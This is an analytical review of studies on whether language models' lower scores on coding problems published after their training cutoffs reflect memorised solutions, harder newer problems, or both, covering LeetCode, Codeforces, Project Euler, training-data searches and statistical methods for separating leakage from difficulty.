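Arefin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 generalises significantly better than GPT-3.5. The drop supports this when measured as a share of the older score, of which GPT-4 lost 60% and GPT-3.5 lost 76%. In percentage points, both models' scores fell by almost the same amount (39 and 40). The simplest evidence for the conclusion is that GPT-4 solved 67 of the 254 newer problems and GPT-3.5 solved 32.

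Still, GPT-4's score on newer problems was about three quarters of its score on older ones for easy LeetCode problems, but only a seventh for the easiest band on Codeforces.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), written by a Microsoft team with early access to GPT-4, tested the model on 100 LeetCode problems posted after 8 October 2022, more than a year after its training cutoff. GPT-4 solved 38 of them at the first attempt, which was about the success rate of people in LeetCode's own contests and well above that of OpenAI's earlier models. This seemed hard to reconcile with He's ten failures, because a model that relied on remembered solutions would not be expected to match human contestants on problems it had never seen.

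The Microsoft test has no older problems, so it can't measure a drop. The percentages in *Sparks* correspond to 22 easy, 50 medium and 28 hard problems. At the rates in the table above, GPT-4 would solve about 68% of such a set if the problems were old and about 32% if they were new. Its actual score of 38% is close to the second figure, and with only 100 problems the difference of 6 points could easily be chance. The Microsoft result is therefore consistent with the large drop in the table.

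Commenters in 2023 suggested that LeetCode's new problems are often not really new, which could explain the contrast between the two websites. Arefin and colleagues describe most of the site's problems as inspired by, or taken directly from, interview questions at large technology companies. A candidate posts an interview question on a discussion board, and LeetCode later publishes a version of it. By then, the question may have been circulating with solutions for years. A problem published in November 2022 could therefore have been in GPT-4's training data in nearly the same words.

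Codeforces organisers, by contrast, want problems whose key idea is new, because contestants compete for ratings and a problem that some of them had already met would make the contest unfair. A problem's publication date on Codeforces is therefore a better guide than its date on LeetCode to when it first appeared anywhere. If this is right, the Codeforces drop measures the difference between seen and unseen problems more accurately, and LeetCode's newer group includes some problems that the models had seen in training.

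This explanation may be incomplete. Coignion and colleagues say that the problems they took from 2023 are "always original", because LeetCode publishes them for its contests. The students who checked problems for Liu, Tang and colleagues also found no disguised repeats, although they covered only problems on LeetCode.

GPT-3.5's scores also limit how many of the newer problems can be near-copies. It has the same cutoff as GPT-4, so it should have seen most of the same interview questions. In the study by Arefin and colleagues, it solved 60% of older medium problems and 14% of newer ones. If it solves disguised copies at the same rate as older problems, at most about 22% of the newer medium problems can be copies. GPT-4 solved 71% of older medium problems, so it would gain about 16 points from these copies, half of the 32% it scored on newer ones. The other half would have to come from problems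 that were new to it. The calculation is rough, since GPT-4 may be better at recognising a disguised problem, but it suggests that hidden copies can't account for most of GPT-4's success on new LeetCode problems without some further assumption.

It seems more likely that GPT-4 was generalising only a little on LeetCode, and that Codeforces required more generalisation than it could manage. A new LeetCode problem can be original and still be a familiar kind of exercise in a new setting, such as a search through a grid or a count kept in a lookup table. GPT-4 had thousands of examples of such exercises to learn from. A new Codeforces problem, even an easy one, more often depends on a small observation that is specific to that problem and that no standard technique supplies. The difficulty labels may also play a part, since "easy" may not mean the same thing on both sites.

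### How the sizes compare

| Study | Model | Platform | Dividing date | Older / newer problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | GPT-4 | Codeforces (easy) | Before 2021 against recent | 10 / 10 | 100 points |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Codeforces | September 2021 | 4,957 in all | 70, 44 and 11 points, from the easiest band to the hardest |
| Liu, Tang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | LeetCode | 1 January 2022 | 374 / 354 | 48 points |
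| Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | LeetCode | Five periods | 2,033 in all | Hard problems: from over 50% to about 10% |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | LeetCode | 2016–2020 against 2022 | 120 / 120 | 47 points |
| Arefin and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | LeetCode | September 2021 | 469 / 254 | 40 points |
| Arefin and colleagues | GPT-4 | LeetCode | September 2021 | 469 / 254 | 39 points |
| Coignion and colleagues | Copilot and seven open models | LeetCode | Popular older problems against 2023 | 300 / 204 | About nine tenths of the score |
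| Bubeck and colleagues | Early GPT-4 | LeetCode | 8 October 2022 | 0 / 100 | No older group; 38% on newer problems |

Some of the spread between the studies disappears when their results are matched for difficulty and programming language. Tian and colleagues used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems, and worked only in Python. Liu, Tang and colleagues used twice as many medium problems as easy or hard ones, and averaged over five languages, including C, in which ChatGPT was weak. When Tian's results are reweighted to the same 1:2:1 mix and compared with the other study's Python results alone, both studies show a drop of 51 points, from about 75% to 24%, even though they used different samples, prompts and versions of GPT-3.5.

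After the same adjustment, GPT-3.5's score in *Unmasking the giant* drops 41 points, from 59% on older problems to 18% on newer ones. Most of the difference between the studies is in the scores on older problems. *Unmasking the giant* also asked for extra code to run the solution, and it used a disproportionate number of dynamic programming problems. GPT-3.5 solved only 32% of the older problems of that type. Either factor could have lowered the score on older problems and so limited the size of the drop.

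The 100-point drop that He found is due in large part to his small sample, and the popularity of the older problems explains much of the tenfold fall in the study of Copilot and the open models. But no adjustment for sample or difficulty mix reconciles GPT-4's results on Codeforces and LeetCode. Its score fell 70 points in the easiest Codeforces band, three times its drop on easy LeetCode problems, from a similar starting score.

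## What direct evidence is there that models recall solutions?

These studies all sort problems by date, but a model can do worse on later questions for reasons other than recall. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after each model's training cutoff. None of the models could have memorised an outcome, yet four of the five did better on the older questions, because models have more information about the period close to their cutoff. Algorithms don't go out of date as news does, so this effect should matter less for code, but it is a reason to look for evidence other than dates.

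If models recall solutions, they should do better on problems with more copies online, and they should sometimes produce information they could not have worked out. Where the training data are public, researchers can also search the data for copies or insert copies of their own.

### Success and the number of copies on GitHub

Roberts and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better on problems with more copies online. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to June 2023 and had each model write one program per problem. To estimate how common a problem is online, they counted mentions of its title or ID in public GitHub repositories that refer to Codeforces, a count they call GitHub presence.

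They then fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with a result when the other factors stay the same. The result here was the share of a problem's test cases that the model's program passed:

log(odds of passing a test) = a + b × log(difficulty rating) + c × log(GitHub presence)

They estimated a, b and c separately for problems from before and after September 2021. The odds of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so a 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 37% chance means odds of 0.59. An odds ratio is how many times larger the odds become when one factor goes up by one unit. The odds ratio for GitHub presence is e to the power c, and a ratio of 1 means that GitHub presence has no association with passing.

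For GPT-4, the odds ratio for GitHub presence was 1.045 before the cutoff (95% interval 1.039 to 1.051) and 1.000 after it (0.986 to 1.014). Recall would produce this pattern. If widely copied problems were easier for the model in some way that the ratings miss, they should have been easier after the cutoff too.

The association is very small, however. One unit on the logarithmic scale means about 2.7 times as many mentions, and it goes with 1.045 times the odds of passing. For GPT-4, which had a pass rate of 37% on the older problems, that is an increase to 38%. A hundred times as many mentions go with an increase of about five percentage points.

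GPT-4's pass rate on the newer problems was 16%. Raising it to 37% through this association alone would take more than a hundred billion times as many GitHub mentions, so the number of mentions does not account for the drop.

Recall itself may have a larger effect than the odds ratio suggests. The regression compares older problems that have many mentions with older problems that have fewer, and nearly all of them had solutions on Codeforces itself. If the first few copies produce most of the effect, further copies will add little. The count also misses every solution posted without the problem's title or ID, and errors of this kind usually make an association look weaker than it is. The odds ratio is therefore evidence that exposure matters, but a poor estimate of how much.

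In 2024 Roberts, Thakur and colleagues published the study under a new title, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, with slightly different numbers. GPT-4's odds ratio before the cutoff is 1.044, from 6,693 problems instead of 6,738, although the text still describes a 4.5% increase in the odds. The odds ratio after the cutoff is still 1.000.

The bigger change is that the first version concluded that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had probably trained on the problems, while the published version concludes this only for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's ratios are 1.023 before the cutoff and 1.014 after it, with overlapping intervals. The published version also adds Google's Code Bison, whose ratios are 1.033 before its cutoff and 1.023 after it, but only 217 problems came after that cutoff, too few to conclude much.

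Even GPT-4's result is less certain than its narrow intervals suggest. The regression treats every test as a separate trial, but a program's results on tests of the same problem are not independent, because a correct program passes them all. This matters less for the example tests printed in the problem statements, since each problem has only a few. On those tests alone, GPT-4's ratios are 1.043 and 0.998, almost the same as before, but the intervals are wider and overlap. The gap between the two ratios is a little over two standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

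Roberts and colleagues found a result that seems to go against recall. Doubling a problem's difficulty rating cut GPT-4's odds of passing a test by about 82% for problems from before the cutoff and 67% for later ones. If GPT-4 were recalling solutions, difficulty should matter less before the cutoff, because a remembered solution should help with hard problems as much as with easy ones.

The scoring may explain this. The team left out tests whose text Codeforces had abridged for length, which made it easier for slow programs to pass. In one published sample output, GPT-4 passes every remaining test of a new problem rated 2800 with a program that checks every stretch of a list. That program would almost certainly run out of time on the full tests. Passes like this raise the score on hard new problems and make difficulty look less important. They may also partly explain why GPT-4 has a 16%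 pass rate here, when Huang and colleagues found that it solved no new problems in their upper two difficulty bands.

Roberts and colleagues could not rule out a hidden factor behind the drop, but they did check whether the mix of difficulty ratings changed at the cutoff, and they report no significant difference (p = 0.995). However, their test statistic, 0.073, is implausibly small for more than a thousand problems. They appear to have run the test on proportions instead of counts, which makes it almost incapable of detecting a change. Scaled up to the 1,378 newer problems in the regression, the statistic would be about 100, and anything above 8 is significant. The change is modest, though. The share of problems in each quarter of the difficulty scale typically shifted by about seven percentage points, and the regression adjusts for difficulty ratings anyway.

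### Titles and tags

Roberts and colleagues also tested more directly whether the models remembered the problems. They gave the models a problem's ID and asked for its title, then gave them both the ID and title and asked for the problem's tags. Tags are labels, such as "graphs", that Codeforces uses to indicate a problem's intended approach and difficulty.

GitHub presence made no difference to how well either model reproduced titles, before or after the cutoff. This may not count as evidence against memorisation, because the test may not measure memory at all. The fitted equations imply that GPT-4 got roughly a quarter of the title words right for a typical problem in both periods. If it did about as well on problems it had never seen, its score must come mostly from something other than memory, such as guessing common words.

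Roberts and colleagues write that the models did worse on tags for problems with more GitHub presence, but their tables show this only for GPT-3.5, with an odds ratio of 0.959 before the cutoff. GPT-4's ratio of 0.991 is not significantly different from 1 (p = 0.195). They suggest that people who copy a problem tend to leave out its tags, which would explain why extra copies don't improve the models' results but not why they would worsen them.

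The overall level of tag recall is more informative than its association with GitHub. The same equations imply that GPT-4 reproduced a little over a third of the tag words for a typical older problem and about a fifth for a newer one. It could guess from the title in both cases, and the mix of tags on the site hardly changed, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 had seen the tags of many older problems. This suggests that the model had retained details of individual Codeforces problems, although knowing that a problem involves graphs is much less than knowing its solution.

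### Answers without a program

The clearest case of recall comes from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles. People are meant to solve them by writing a program, but the site checks only the final answer, usually a single number. One early puzzle asks for the sum of all prime numbers below two million. A short program finds the answer, 142,913,828,922, almost at once. A model that can't run code has no realistic way to calculate it, so if it gives the right number, it has almost certainly seen that number before.

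Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for only the answers to puzzles. The models solved some of the 765 puzzles from before the cutoff but none of the 72 from after it (the paper's text has 73). Among the older puzzles, GPT-4's odds of a correct answer rose by 48% for each unit of log GitHub presence, so the odds were about two and a half times as high for a puzzle with ten times as many mentions. The corresponding increase on Codeforces was 4.5%. GPT-3.5's increase on the puzzles was 27%, which was not statistically significant.

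Some of the correct answers may still come from calculation rather than recall. The first puzzle on the site is to find the sum of all multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic. But that would not explain why GPT-4 did better on puzzles with more copies online, even after adjusting for difficulty.

Roberts and colleagues built partly on a 2023 post by Chris Cundy, *GPT-4 Memorizes Project Euler Numerical Solutions*. An informal GitHub project, *GPT 4 ChatGPT Project Euler*, reports that ChatGPT sometimes wrote a correct program for an altered puzzle and then gave the answer to the original one, which is an even clearer sign of recall.

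Still, a Project Euler answer, which may be only a dozen digits long, is much easier to memorise than a program. A model also can't remember half of the answer and work out the rest. On LeetCode and Codeforces, it can combine a partly remembered solution with general skill, so recall is much harder to separate from skill.

### The same problems in four programming languages

Comparing programming languages can help separate recall from difficulty, because the problems are the same in each. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 721 LeetCode problems from 2021 to 2025 in Java, Scala, OCaml and Haskell. The last three support functional programming, which builds programs from mathematical functions instead of step-by-step commands.

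GPT-4o scored 52.0% in Java on problems from before its training cutoff and 32.8% on later ones. In Scala, its score fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. Lang and colleagues describe its accuracy in OCaml and Haskell as "low and stable" throughout. If the newer problems were simply harder, its score should have fallen in all four languages. Lang and colleagues think the difference arises because the training data contains little OCaml or Haskell code. LeetCode also provides no templates for those two languages, so people have less reason to post LeetCode solutions in them.

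Low starting scores don't explain this pattern very well, although they could hide a drop. Scores in Java and Scala each fell by a little under 40%. GPT-4o solved 27% of all the problems in Haskell, so a proportional drop there would be about 10 points, which should be visible. It solved 36% in OCaml, close to its 39% in Scala, so a proportional drop there would be even larger.

Scala's overall score of 39% is higher than both its 35.8% before the cutoff and its 21.6% after it, which is impossible if those two figures together cover all the problems. Lang and colleagues divided the problems into six periods, so the two figures may cover only some of those periods, or they may come from a separate run. Until this discrepancy is explained, the contrast between the languages is suggestive at best.

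### Searching the training data

OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training data secret, but some weaker models were trained on public collections that anyone can search. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two of these, the Pile and the Stack, for solutions to two standard sets of short Python problems. The sets were HumanEval, the 164 problems that OpenAI wrote to test Codex, and the 500-problem test portion of MBPP, which crowd workers wrote.

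Riddell and colleagues moved a window through the training files one character at a time and scored how closely each stretch of text matched the published solution. For each problem, they kept the 500 closest matches and compared them with the solution again using Dolos, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and layout. They counted a problem as seen if either method found a perfect match.

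By this definition, the Stack contained solutions to 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of MBPP, even though its creators had tried to remove both sets. The Pile contained solutions to 12.2% of HumanEval and 3.6% of MBPP. The next table shows how the largest models did on seen and unseen problems. The accuracies on seen problems are calculated from the overall scores and the scores after removing those problems.

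| Test set | Model | Training data | Seen problems | Accuracy on seen | Accuracy on unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | StarCoderBase | Stack | 104 | 71% | 34% |
| MBPP | Pythia | Pile | 18 | 39% | 17% |
| MBPP | CodeGen-NL | Pile | 18 | 50% | 18% |
| HumanEval | StarCoderBase | Stack | 31 | 65% | 23% |
| HumanEval | Pythia | Pile | 20 | 50% | 4% |
| HumanEval | CodeGen-NL | Pile | 20 | 60% | 8% |

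Every model did far better on the problems it had seen. In MBPP, this doesn't seem to be because those problems are easier, though short, simple solutions may be more likely to turn up in training data. Riddell and colleagues found that models trained on the Pile generally did worse on the MBPP problems whose solutions are in the Stack than on the rest. The same check isn't much use for HumanEval, because the Stack and the Pile contain solutions to many of the same problems.

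This is the best evidence so far that having the solution in the training data improves coding scores. StarCoderBase's gap of 37 points on MBPP is close to the drops of 40 to 50 points for GPT-3.5 on LeetCode. But a match doesn't always mean that the model saw a solution to that problem. One MBPP problem is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. A near match in the Stack is a function called is_simple, which applies the same one-line test to a graph. As with Two Sum, a model that has learned this common trick could solve the MBPP problem without having memorised a solution to it.

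Estimates of contamination also depend heavily on the method. *MHPP* (2024) used a different detection tool and reported that 65.4% of MBPP's test problems are contaminated, about three times the share Riddell and colleagues found in the Stack.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which describes a DeepMind system for contest problems, reports a larger search for copied code than the clone check by Liu, Tang and colleagues. The researchers measured the longest piece of text that each of AlphaCode's correct programs shared with the training data, and did the same for programs written by people. The shared pieces were of similar length, and most were routine code for reading the input. The test problems were newer than the training data, so AlphaCode had no stored solutions to them. The search is good evidence that AlphaCode did not assemble solutions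 to new problems from pieces of old ones, but it doesn't show how the system would have solved problems it had already seen.

### Leaks into newer models

Test problems keep spreading after publication. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) found every HumanEval prompt on GitHub at least 43 times, with a median of 99.

They also gave an unnamed commercial model HumanEval prompts with so much text missing that the task was ambiguous. In the examples they print, the model still produced HumanEval's published solution exactly. This is hard to explain without recall, since the prompt alone did not determine which program to write.

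A model can also learn test problems indirectly. Developers often train models on synthetic data, which here means problems and solutions generated by another model, and some of these closely resemble the test problems. When Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset, to the training of one of their own company's models, its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score did not change on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems they had commissioned as a replacement.

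The lack of improvement on LBPP suggests that the extra training taught the model little beyond HumanEval-style problems. But LBPP is harder than HumanEval, because the annotators had to write problems that a strong in-house model could not solve. The gap between GPT-4's scores of 82% on HumanEval and 53% on LBPP is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

Changes in the models' ranking are somewhat better evidence of recall than lower scores, because a harder test can lower every model's score without reordering them. Mistral Large came first of 28 models on HumanEval and fifth on LBPP, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from third to first. However, some models may cope better with harder problems, and scores on the two sets are strongly correlated overall.

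### Inserting test questions on purpose

Outsiders can't run the ideal experiment on GPT-4, but Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran it on their own models in *Hubble*, using question answering instead of code. They trained pairs of models on the same English text, but added test questions and their answers to the data for one model in each pair. The main models have one or eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 100 or 500 billion tokens.

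Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many times each question would appear, from 0 to 256. Questions that appear often are therefore no easier, on average, than those that never appear. This removes the main weakness of the comparisons by date and the searches through public data.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, adding a single copy of the test questions to the training data raised accuracy on those questions in three of the test sets, which cover trivia, everyday physical reasoning and choosing how a passage continues. The models mostly did not improve on other questions from the same sets, so they had learned particular answers rather than how to do the task. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous sentence refers to, the models did worse on inserted questions than on unseen ones when the test format differed from the training format. If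 recall is this narrow, rewording a problem might prevent it.

The same number of copies had less effect when the models were trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones. The final model had forgotten the questions when Wei and colleagues inserted them only during the first quarter of training.

These results make it plausible that GPT-4 memorised some solutions and not others, but they don't show how many. GPT-4 is presumably far larger than the Hubble models, which makes memorisation more likely, but its training data are presumably far larger too, which makes it less likely. For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as in the largest Hubble run. A model may not memorise a solution that appears once in that much text, but it is much more likely to memorise a solution to a problem like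 3Sum, which has thousands of copies on GitHub.

Writing out a program also requires a model to remember more than picking the right answer from a list does. Hubble's closest test of this uses passages from Wikipedia. After training on four copies of the passages, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted them measurably better than passages it had not seen. The model needed sixteen copies to be measurably better at reproducing them word for word.

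## Are the newer problems simply harder, and how can one tell?

A model can score higher on a problem if its training data included the solution, but this may not fully explain why scores drop on problems published after the training cutoff, because those problems may also be harder.

### Difficulty drift

Difficulty drift is a change over time in how hard newly published problems are, including among problems with the same difficulty label. *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024) measured it on Codewars, a site that grades its exercises, called kata, by difficulty. It found that both the language model it tested and the site's human users did worse on newer kata than on older ones, and that the model's decline was steeper. Leaving aside the most complex exercises, the model did better than people on the oldest kata but worse on newer basic and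 intermediate ones.

The study offers two explanations. Grading may have become stricter, so that a 2024 kata is harder than a 2013 kata with the same grade. Or solutions to the older kata may have spread, so that people copy them and models train on them. If solutions have spread, human results are a less reliable measure of difficulty, since people look up answers too. The model's steeper decline would fit with it relying on recall more than people did, but the model could also be more sensitive than people to the same increase in difficulty.

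Programmers sometimes complain that newer contest problems are harder. In the forum thread *Why has bronze gotten so much harder?*, a student preparing for the USA Computing Olympiad had little trouble with problems from 2016 to 2021 at Bronze, its lowest level, but found those from the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons much harder. Someone replied that the contest now has different problem writers, who can't see how many contestants solved each problem. On Codeforces, the user JeffLegendPower wrote that recent problems rated 1500 felt harder than old ones rated 2000 and needed more mathematics, but another user put this down to a lack of skill.

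Old problems can also feel easier over time without any drift. An idea that was new in a 2015 contest may appear in hundreds of tutorials by 2021, and anyone who has read a few will find the 2015 problem easier than the original contestants did. A model could likewise do better on the old problem because it learned a technique that has since become common, without having memorised a solution to that problem.

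The best available evidence for LeetCode is the share of human submissions that pass. In the data of Liu, Tang and colleagues, this share was about the same for older and newer problems, and in the data of Arefin and colleagues it fell from 51% to 45%. Neither result suggests a large increase in difficulty, but such figures can change for reasons other than difficulty. Coignion and colleagues submitted the same GitHub Copilot programs to LeetCode at the start and end of their tests. LeetCode ranks a program's speed against other users' solutions, and Copilot's overall rank fell from 77 to 54. The researchers attribute the fall to the passage of time and to their own submissions. Pass rates may be steadier than speed rankings, but they mix people competing under a time limit with people who submitted years later and may have read the solution.

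Newer problems may also cover a different mix of topics. In the study by Arefin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved 53% of the older problems but only 32% of the older ones on dynamic programming. If one problem in ten switched from another topic to dynamic programming, the model's average would fall by two or three percentage points. Tian and colleagues found a large drop even with the topics balanced, so the topic mix is unlikely to matter much.

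### Matching by label and by contest rating

Most of the LeetCode studies compared old and new problems with the same difficulty label. This controls for the share of hard problems, but newer problems could still be harder than older ones with the same label. That could explain some of the drop in ChatGPT's solve rates, but probably not most of it. In the study by Liu, Tang and colleagues, ChatGPT solved 40% of the older hard problems but only 14% of the newer medium ones. If memory didn't help it, the newer medium problems must have been much harder for it than the older hard ones. The other two studies that give rates for each label show the same pattern, with 43% against 18% and 29% against 14%. LeetCode's users should have noticed if problems had become harder by more than a whole difficulty level, yet their pass rates hardly changed.

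Ratings from contest results measure difficulty more finely than labels do. *Leetcode Problem Rating Project*, by the LeetCode user zerotrac, uses an Elo-based method to estimate such ratings for problems from LeetCode's contests, except the first 62 weekly ones. With them, researchers could compare a 2019 problem rated 1700 with a 2022 problem rated 1700, instead of two "medium" problems. The ratings also avoid a weakness of LeetCode's pass rates, because contestants had to solve the problems before solutions were available online.

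Codeforces gives problems official difficulty ratings, and Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's score fell at every rating level after September 2021. However, a rating measures difficulty relative to the people who competed at the time. If contestants rated 1500 are more skilled today than in 2015, a new problem rated 1500 is harder than an old one. A reply to JeffLegendPower blames inflation in users' ratings, but inflation would make a new 1500 problem easier than an old one, because the same skill, and therefore the same problem, would now get a higher rating.

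The Elo formula can be used to estimate how much rating drift would explain the Codeforces results. In the easiest band, GPT-4 went from 81% to 12%. For a contestant of fixed skill, that drop corresponds to problems becoming about 600 points harder with no change in their official rating. JeffLegendPower's impression, taken literally, is of a shift of more than 500 points, which would be nearly enough. But the shift would have to have been sudden, because GPT-4's scores fell steeply around September 2021 instead of declining over many years.

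Contest ratings also measure how hard a problem is for people, which may differ from how hard it is for a model. Longer inputs or more mathematics could affect people and models differently. Matching old and new problems by rating therefore makes drift in difficulty a much less likely explanation of the drop, but can't exclude it.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

The date that separates old problems from new ones is uncertain too. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from a model's effective cutoff for a particular source, such as Wikipedia. It defines the effective cutoff as the date of the version of the source that the model matches best.

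To find each model's effective cutoff, researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated the model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a low value suggests that the text is familiar. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

For some models, this date was years earlier than expected. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting versions from the middle of 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. They give two reasons:

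- Much of the data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and even its recent collections contain a lot of old material. A 2023 collection includes versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016.
- Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses many copies that differ only slightly, for instance in their spacing. The old versions therefore remain in the data and outnumber the new one.

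People rarely rewrite a coding problem after publication, so it resembles a newspaper article more than a Wikipedia article. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on *New York Times* articles, and perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the web data in those models' training sets ended. The effective cutoff therefore matched the stated one.

They did not test code, but their results suggest that a model's stated cutoff is a reasonable guide to the last problems it could have seen. The results also suggest that exposure declines as the cutoff approaches, because a problem from 2016 may appear in many collections of web pages, while one from the last months before the cutoff may appear in only a few.

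### LiveCodeBench

The 2023 studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all divide problems at around the same date, so comparing models with different training cutoffs is a better test of whether newer problems are harder. If each model's score falls at its own cutoff, a change in the problems is unlikely to explain it, because such a change should affect every model's score at the same date.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a growing collection of dated contest problems, so researchers can test any model on problems published after the model's training cutoff. By May 2024 it had 511 problems from the previous thirteen months, of which 267 came from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. Jain and colleagues avoided the hardest contests because a test on which every model scores close to zero can't distinguish between them. They tested 52 models and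 had each write ten programs per problem.

Some models did much worse on LeetCode problems from after a certain date:

- DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model dropped sharply on problems from after August 2023, just before its release. The base version, which had not had the final stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, went from about 60% on the May problems to about zero on the September ones.
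- OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped on problems from November 2023 onwards, the month that the paper gives as its cutoff.
- Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, went from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

The enlarged edition of *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) has 612 problems and also reports that a Claude model does worse on problems released after April 2024. The model is probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training cutoff is that month.

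LeetCode supplies only about 18 of the benchmark's problems each month, so a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points. The fall from 60% to zero is far larger than that, but small changes from month to month could easily be chance.

A drift in difficulty does not easily explain the dates of these drops. If LeetCode's contests had suddenly become harder in September 2023, GPT-4o's scores should have dropped then, not two months later. GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff of April 2023 is earlier than every problem in the benchmark, so it could not have memorised solutions to the older ones. Jain and colleagues found no drastic change in its scores from month to month.

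On AtCoder problems, all the models' scores were fairly stable over time. This rules out causes that would affect every platform, such as a general trend towards harder contests, but not a change at LeetCode alone. The stable scores may just mean that the training data contained many more LeetCode solutions than AtCoder ones.

Differences in the benchmark's tests could make newer problems seem harder than they are. LeetCode doesn't publish its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write programs that generate test inputs. For some of the more recent problems, they also added tests that had caused submissions to fail on LeetCode. A program with a subtle bug might therefore pass on a problem from May 2023 but fail on an equally hard one from 2024. But stricter tests would lower every model's score on newer problems, and GPT-4 Turbo's results were steady, so the effect was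 probably small.

Scores did not drop visibly for every model with a cutoff in this period. The 2024 edition reports no drastic change for the Claude 3 models, which have a cutoff of August 2023. Whether a model's scores drop visibly after its cutoff presumably depends on how many solutions its training data contained and how much the model retained.

### Why the scores alone cannot settle it

Zhang and Stadie show that the problem with comparing old and new scores is a logical one, which a larger sample would not solve. They divide a model's score on problems from before its cutoff into two parts:

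observed score = honest performance + leakage

Honest performance is the score the model would get from legitimate knowledge alone. Leakage is the extra score it gets because its training data contained information about the answers. The only assumptions are that leakage is never negative and is zero after the cutoff. Honest performance can change over time in any way, whether because problems become harder or because the model knows more about some periods than others.

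On problems published after the model's training cutoff, the observed score is the honest performance. On older problems, researchers see only the sum of honest performance and leakage. The proof supposes that some fraction of the observed score on the old problems, anywhere from none to all, is leakage and the rest is honest performance. Every such division gives a possible honest score, fits the observed scores on the old problems exactly, and leaves the new problems unaffected, so researchers can't tell from the scores which division is correct. Testing more problems gives a more precise value for the sum but doesn't help separate its parts.

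ChatGPT scored 68.41% on older LeetCode problems. If we treat all of those problems as pre-cutoff, leakage could account for anywhere from 0 to 68.41 points of that score.

| Leakage (points) | Honest performance on older problems | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.41% | The newer problems are harder for ChatGPT, and this explains the whole drop |
| 24.07 | 44.34% | Leakage and harder problems each explain half the drop |
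| 48.14 | 20.27% | The newer problems are no harder, and leakage explains the whole drop |
| 68.41 | 0% | Without leakage, ChatGPT would have solved none of the older problems |

The last row is absurd, since a model that can solve a fifth of the newer problems could surely solve some of the older ones without leakage. But ruling it out requires an assumption about how hard the two groups are. If the newer problems are at least as hard as the older ones, which seems reasonable given the human pass rates, leakage can account for at most 48.14 points. The first row is also hard to believe, given the direct evidence that models recall solutions, but that evidence comes from outside this comparison.

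Equal scores on old and new problems do not prove that a model is free of contamination. If the newer problems happen to be easier, that could hide the advantage that leakage gave the model on the older ones.

### A jump at the cutoff

Researchers need an extra assumption or extra data to separate the two parts. Zhang and Stadie describe two methods that economists have long used for similar problems.

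One method looks for a sudden change in scores at the cutoff. Suppose problems are getting gradually harder, so that a model's score without leakage falls by one percentage point a month, from 50% five months before the cutoff to 45% at the cutoff and 40% five months after it. Suppose also that leakage adds 10 points to its score on problems from before the cutoff.

The average score is 57.5% over the five months before the cutoff (47.5% plus 10 points from leakage) and 42.5% over the five months after. This 15-point drop overstates the leakage by half. The score is 55% immediately before the cutoff and 45% immediately after, a drop of 10 points, which equals the leakage.

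Comparing problems from just before and just after the cutoff works if performance without memorisation would change smoothly there. Gradual changes in difficulty don't matter, because problems published a few days apart are about equally hard. The method would fail if the website changed its problem writers or its tests in the same month as the cutoff. Narayanan and Kapoor used an informal version of this method when they tested GPT-4 on problems from either side of its cutoff, and so did Huang and colleagues with their sliding window.

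Its practical weakness is that few problems fall close to the cutoff. At LeetCode's rate of about 350 new problems a year, three months on each side of a cutoff would give fewer than 90 problems per group. With success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points either way, so a jump of 10 points could easily be chance, though one of 40 points would be obvious.

### Subtracting a control model's change

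The other method uses a control model, a second model whose cutoff lies outside the period studied. The control model does not lose access to solutions partway through the period, so any change in its score indicates how the problems changed. Subtracting that change from the tested model's change gives a difference-in-differences estimate.

In the example above, suppose the control model scores 70% on problems from before the tested model's cutoff and 65% on problems from after it.

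| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 57.5% | 42.5% | 15 |
| Control model | 70% | 65% | 5 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | 10 |

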